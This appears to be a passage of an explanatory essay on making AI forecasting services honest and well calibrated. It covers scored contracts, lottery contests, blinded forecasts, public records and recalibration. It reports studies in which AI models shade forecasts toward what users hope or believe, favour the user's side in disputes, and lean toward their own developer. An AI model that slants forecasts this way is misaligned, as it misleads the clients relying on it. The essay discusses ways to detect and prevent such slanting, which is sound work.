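An AI can also sharply reduce its calibration error just by learning the base rate, meaning how often the event happens. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an AI to judge its own chance of success in simulated household tasks, and calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Before training, the AI's average confidence was 47.5%, but it succeeded only 5.7% of the time. Much of the improvement came from learning how rarely it succeeded. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better), compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained versions.

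### Does later training undo the gain?

A developer who has trained a good forecaster may then add preference training to make it pleasant to talk to. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on a range of questions, and that later training to follow instructions broke their calibration.

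Preference training can amplify a slight preference among raters. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it also makes models favour one option too strongly on multiple-choice questions. The preference-trained models in the study had calibration errors of 14% to 20%. Further training designed to restore calibration largely reversed the damage, cutting the errors to between 2% and 7%.

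Neither study began with a model trained on real-world outcomes, so it is unclear how much of that gain would survive. The safest approach is probably to leave the forecasting model unchanged and use a second model for conversation. A developer who wants a single model should at least retest its calibration after every update. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration gets worse in later training largely because developers don't measure it.

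### Hiding the client's hopes

An AI can't adjust its forecast to a client's hopes if it doesn't know them. One model could receive only the question and the relevant facts, and make the forecast. A second model could then read the client's message and write the explanation, but couldn't change the forecast.

Recent models still shift their forecasts towards what users believe. *CheatBench* (2026) compared forecasts given to a neutral user, a believer and a sceptic. Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 and Google's Gemini moved only 1% to 7% of the way towards 100% for a believer, but 22% to 34% of the way towards 0% for a sceptic. A neutral forecast of 40% would fall to between 26% and 31% for a sceptic. DeepSeek moved about half of the way in either direction. The researchers used only seven questions, chosen because forecasts on them had moved in earlier tests, so typical shifts are probably smaller.

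Telling an AI to ignore the user's side doesn't work well. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) gave two models both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over cleaning, and varied which side was the user's. Both models favoured the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person instead, and the same instruction had little effect on the smaller model, Qwen.

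The bias fell much further when the models saw the answer of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the copy's answer more often when it favoured the user (83% of the time) than when it didn't (76%). A forecasting system should therefore not let a model that knows who the client is overrule one that doesn't. Both models tested are now old, and the test used disputes instead of forecasts, but it is easy to repeat with newer models and probabilities.

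Hiding the client's views can also hide evidence. In the earlier example, a negotiator's remark justified raising a forecast from 40% to 52%. The system could keep most of this information by telling the blind model that "one of the negotiators expects a deal", without saying that the negotiator is the client. The question also needs careful wording, because "Will our new factory be profitable by 2029?" reveals what the client hopes for.

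An AI forecaster can also be biased towards its own developer, whoever the client is. In *Value Leakage* (2026), three of Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability that an AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the investment was in another AI company. Two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and a Gemini model had a small bias in the opposite direction. Leaving out the name of the investment would prevent this bias, but a client who wants a forecast about Anthropic has to name it.

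The second model could still slant the explanation, as a newspaper can slant its report of an accurate unemployment figure. A client could also reword the question until the blind model gives the number they want, so the system should record every attempt. Unlike a calibration chart, that record would show the forecaster's estimate before anyone had a reason to change it.

### Paying for accuracy

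A scored contract ties part of the provider's fee to its Brier score. Suppose a buyer pays $1,000 for each forecast, minus $2,000 times the squared error. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, a provider that forecasts 50% earns $500 either way, and one that shades its forecast by ten points earns $20 less on average. Over 200 such questions, shading would cost the provider $4,000. But if a renewal is worth $50,000 to the provider, shading is still profitable when it raises the chance of renewal by more than eight percentage points.

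The buyer should also choose the questions. Under the same contract, an honest forecast for an event with a 5% chance earns $905 on average, so a provider who chose the questions would pick easy ones. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that such payments are rare outside laboratories. Contests are more common because a single large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay.

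Ordinary forecasting contests reward strategy as well as accuracy. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest, who modelled both the games and the other entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest that picks its winner without any element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy.

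Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters, each one's chance of winning the prize is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where a forecaster's score is 1 minus the squared error. Suppose one forecaster believes 80% and a rival says 90%. In an ordinary contest, the honest forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, a 20% chance. Saying 95% instead raises that to 80%. In the lottery, honesty gives a 50.5% chance of winning and saying 95% lowers it to 49.4%.

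The disadvantage is that the prize often goes to a worse forecaster. To reduce this problem, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough independent questions, this identifies the best forecaster, but the number needed can be very large. If one of two forecasters has a Brier score 0.01 better than the other's, it has a 50.5% chance of winning each lottery and needs about 27,000 questions for a 95% chance of winning the prize. In the earlier pilot example, where the gap was also 0.01, comparing average scores would give the better forecaster the same 95% chance after about 270 questions.

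A leaderboard with hundreds of questions should therefore keep using average scores, since forecasters gain little by exaggerating over that many questions. The lottery is better suited to a prize based on a few questions, where the organiser cares more about getting honest forecasts than about finding the best forecaster.

### Firms that trade on their own forecasts

A firm that bets on its forecasts loses money when they are wrong, even if its clients like them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes two such companies. Preseen's founder said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%. FutureSearch also sells forecasts to the public, and the one in the article cost about $8. Preseen was still testing its service with selected users.

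Trading rewards a firm for accurate forecasts, but also for keeping its best ones to itself. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 50 cents, and the firm believes the chance is 60%. If it buys the contract now, it expects to make 10 cents. If it publishes its forecast first and other traders push the price up to 58 cents, it expects to make only 2 cents. Preseen's founder didn't expect to repeat the Kalshi gains, because the AI had already made the easy profits and competitors were arriving.

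After buying the contract, the firm would gain if its readers pushed the price up, so it would have a reason to publish 70% instead of 60%. This doesn't mean either company does this, but a client should ask whether a provider holds a position in the events it forecasts.

Trading profits are also weak evidence of calibration. In a simulation by Turtel and colleagues, their trained model returned more than 10% by betting one share on each question, even though its Brier score was clearly worse than the market's. If bets are a fixed size and the price is 50%, a forecaster who says 90% when the true chance is 60% makes as much money as one who correctly says 60%.

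A forecaster can be useful to an investor without beating the market. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, the system was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. Bridgewater published the design, which gives away much less than publishing its forecasts would.

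### Publishing every forecast

A complete public record stops a provider from advertising only its successes. Each entry should give the question, the rules for deciding it, the date, the exact version of the AI, the blind forecast and the published one. It should also say which outcome the client hoped for, so that an outsider can calculate the signed error separately for clients who hoped the event would happen and clients who feared it would. The outsider should choose the measures before seeing the results.

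Many clients would not want their questions published. The provider could instead publish a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit, and show the entry to an auditor later. The fingerprint proves the entry is unchanged, but not that the record is complete. A provider could enter both 40% and 60% for the same question and later reveal only the better one. To prevent this, it should number every entry and let the auditor open all of them, including those on questions that never resolved.

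There is little direct evidence that such records change forecasters' behaviour. The Providence restaurant owners who checked the snow forecasts saw an improvement, but they had no control group. Publicity could do harm if readers treat the record as a contest, because forecasters would then have a reason to stand out.

### Correcting forecasts from outside

A buyer with a few hundred resolved forecasts can correct new ones without access to the AI. The usual method, called Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the past results:

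corrected log odds = *a* × original log odds + *b*

An *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, while *b* raises or lowers all of them. With an *a* of 1.5 and a *b* of 0, a forecast of 60% becomes 65% and one of 85% becomes 93%. Alur and colleagues use this method because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when the true chance is 85%. But de Neufville found some AI forecasters overconfident, which would require an *a* below 1. The buyer should therefore estimate the correction from the system's own recent record and re-estimate it whenever the provider changes the model.

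Recalibration almost halved the Brier score of the small models that Atwell and colleagues tested. It may even substitute for training on outcomes, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says researchers still need to compare the two using the same model, data and amount of computing.

A single correction can't undo shading that depends on the client. A forecast of 59% might be an honest 50% raised for an optimist or an honest 68% lowered for a pessimist, so the buyer would need a separate correction for each kind of client. A provider that knows a buyer always subtracts ten points can also add ten more.

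Reference-class forecasting adjusts a new forecast using the outcomes of similar projects. For large projects these outcomes are usually available, even when there is no record of the forecaster's own errors. Suppose a promoter expects 50,000 vehicles a day on a toll road. Traffic on the 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels in Bain's data averaged 77% of the forecast, which suggests 38,500 vehicles a day. The same data give a range of 7,000 to 75,500, which may be more useful to a lender than the average.

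How much a correction for past errors could help depends on whether those errors were mostly in one direction. For the 25 rail projects in the study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, halving the forecasts would have removed nearly all of the average error. For toll-free roads, correcting the average would have achieved little, because traffic was often far above the forecast and often far below it. Both results come from applying the correction to the same projects used to calculate it. A fair test would apply it to later projects, where it could do worse. In Denmark, where the error in road forecasts grew rapidly, a correction based on the early years would have removed very little of the later error.

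The correction also depends on the choice of reference class. The promoter would lower the same forecast of 50,000 to 27,500 using the five Australian toll roads mentioned earlier, but only to 48,750 using the 25 Norwegian ones. The buyer, or someone else with no stake in the project, should choose the class before seeing the forecast.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The methods based on outcomes can't directly check a forecast for 2040. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by then. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, as forecasters were when they underestimated AI progress.

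Consistency checks detect forecasts that can't all be right. If an AI gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, a bettor could sell it bets on both for $1.10 in total and pay out only $1 whatever happens.

Chandak and colleagues found that outcome training made a model's forecasts for events up to 2028 more consistent, reducing such a bettor's potential profit by 44%. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same model, gives a smaller overall improvement of 15%. It also shows that the model got 46% worse at the simple check in this example, while improving on most others.

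A forecast can pass these consistency checks and still be inaccurate. An AI that gives every new medical treatment a 2% chance of success and a 98% chance of failure is consistent, but it could be far too pessimistic. Shorter-term questions, such as whether a cold vaccine will reach its final trials by 2029, provide some evidence of accuracy. But an AI can do well on those and misjudge how quickly people would adopt the vaccine.

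Some forecasts never resolve. If a company decides against building a factory, nobody will find out what the factory would have sold. A buyer can still test for shading by requesting the forecast once as a client who wants the factory and once as a client who opposes it, then comparing the answers.

### What a buyer could ask for

- The Brier score and calibration chart for the exact version on sale, with the number of resolved questions and the score for always forecasting the base rate.
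- A blind forecast, recorded before the system learns what the client wants, and an explanation for any difference from the published number.
- Every past forecast, including unresolved ones, with signed errors for clients who hoped for the event and clients who feared it.
- A fee that depends partly on the Brier score, on questions the buyer has chosen.
- A list of the provider's bets, investments and success fees connected with the events it forecasts.
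- For long-range forecasts, the results of similar past projects and some related questions that will resolve within a year.
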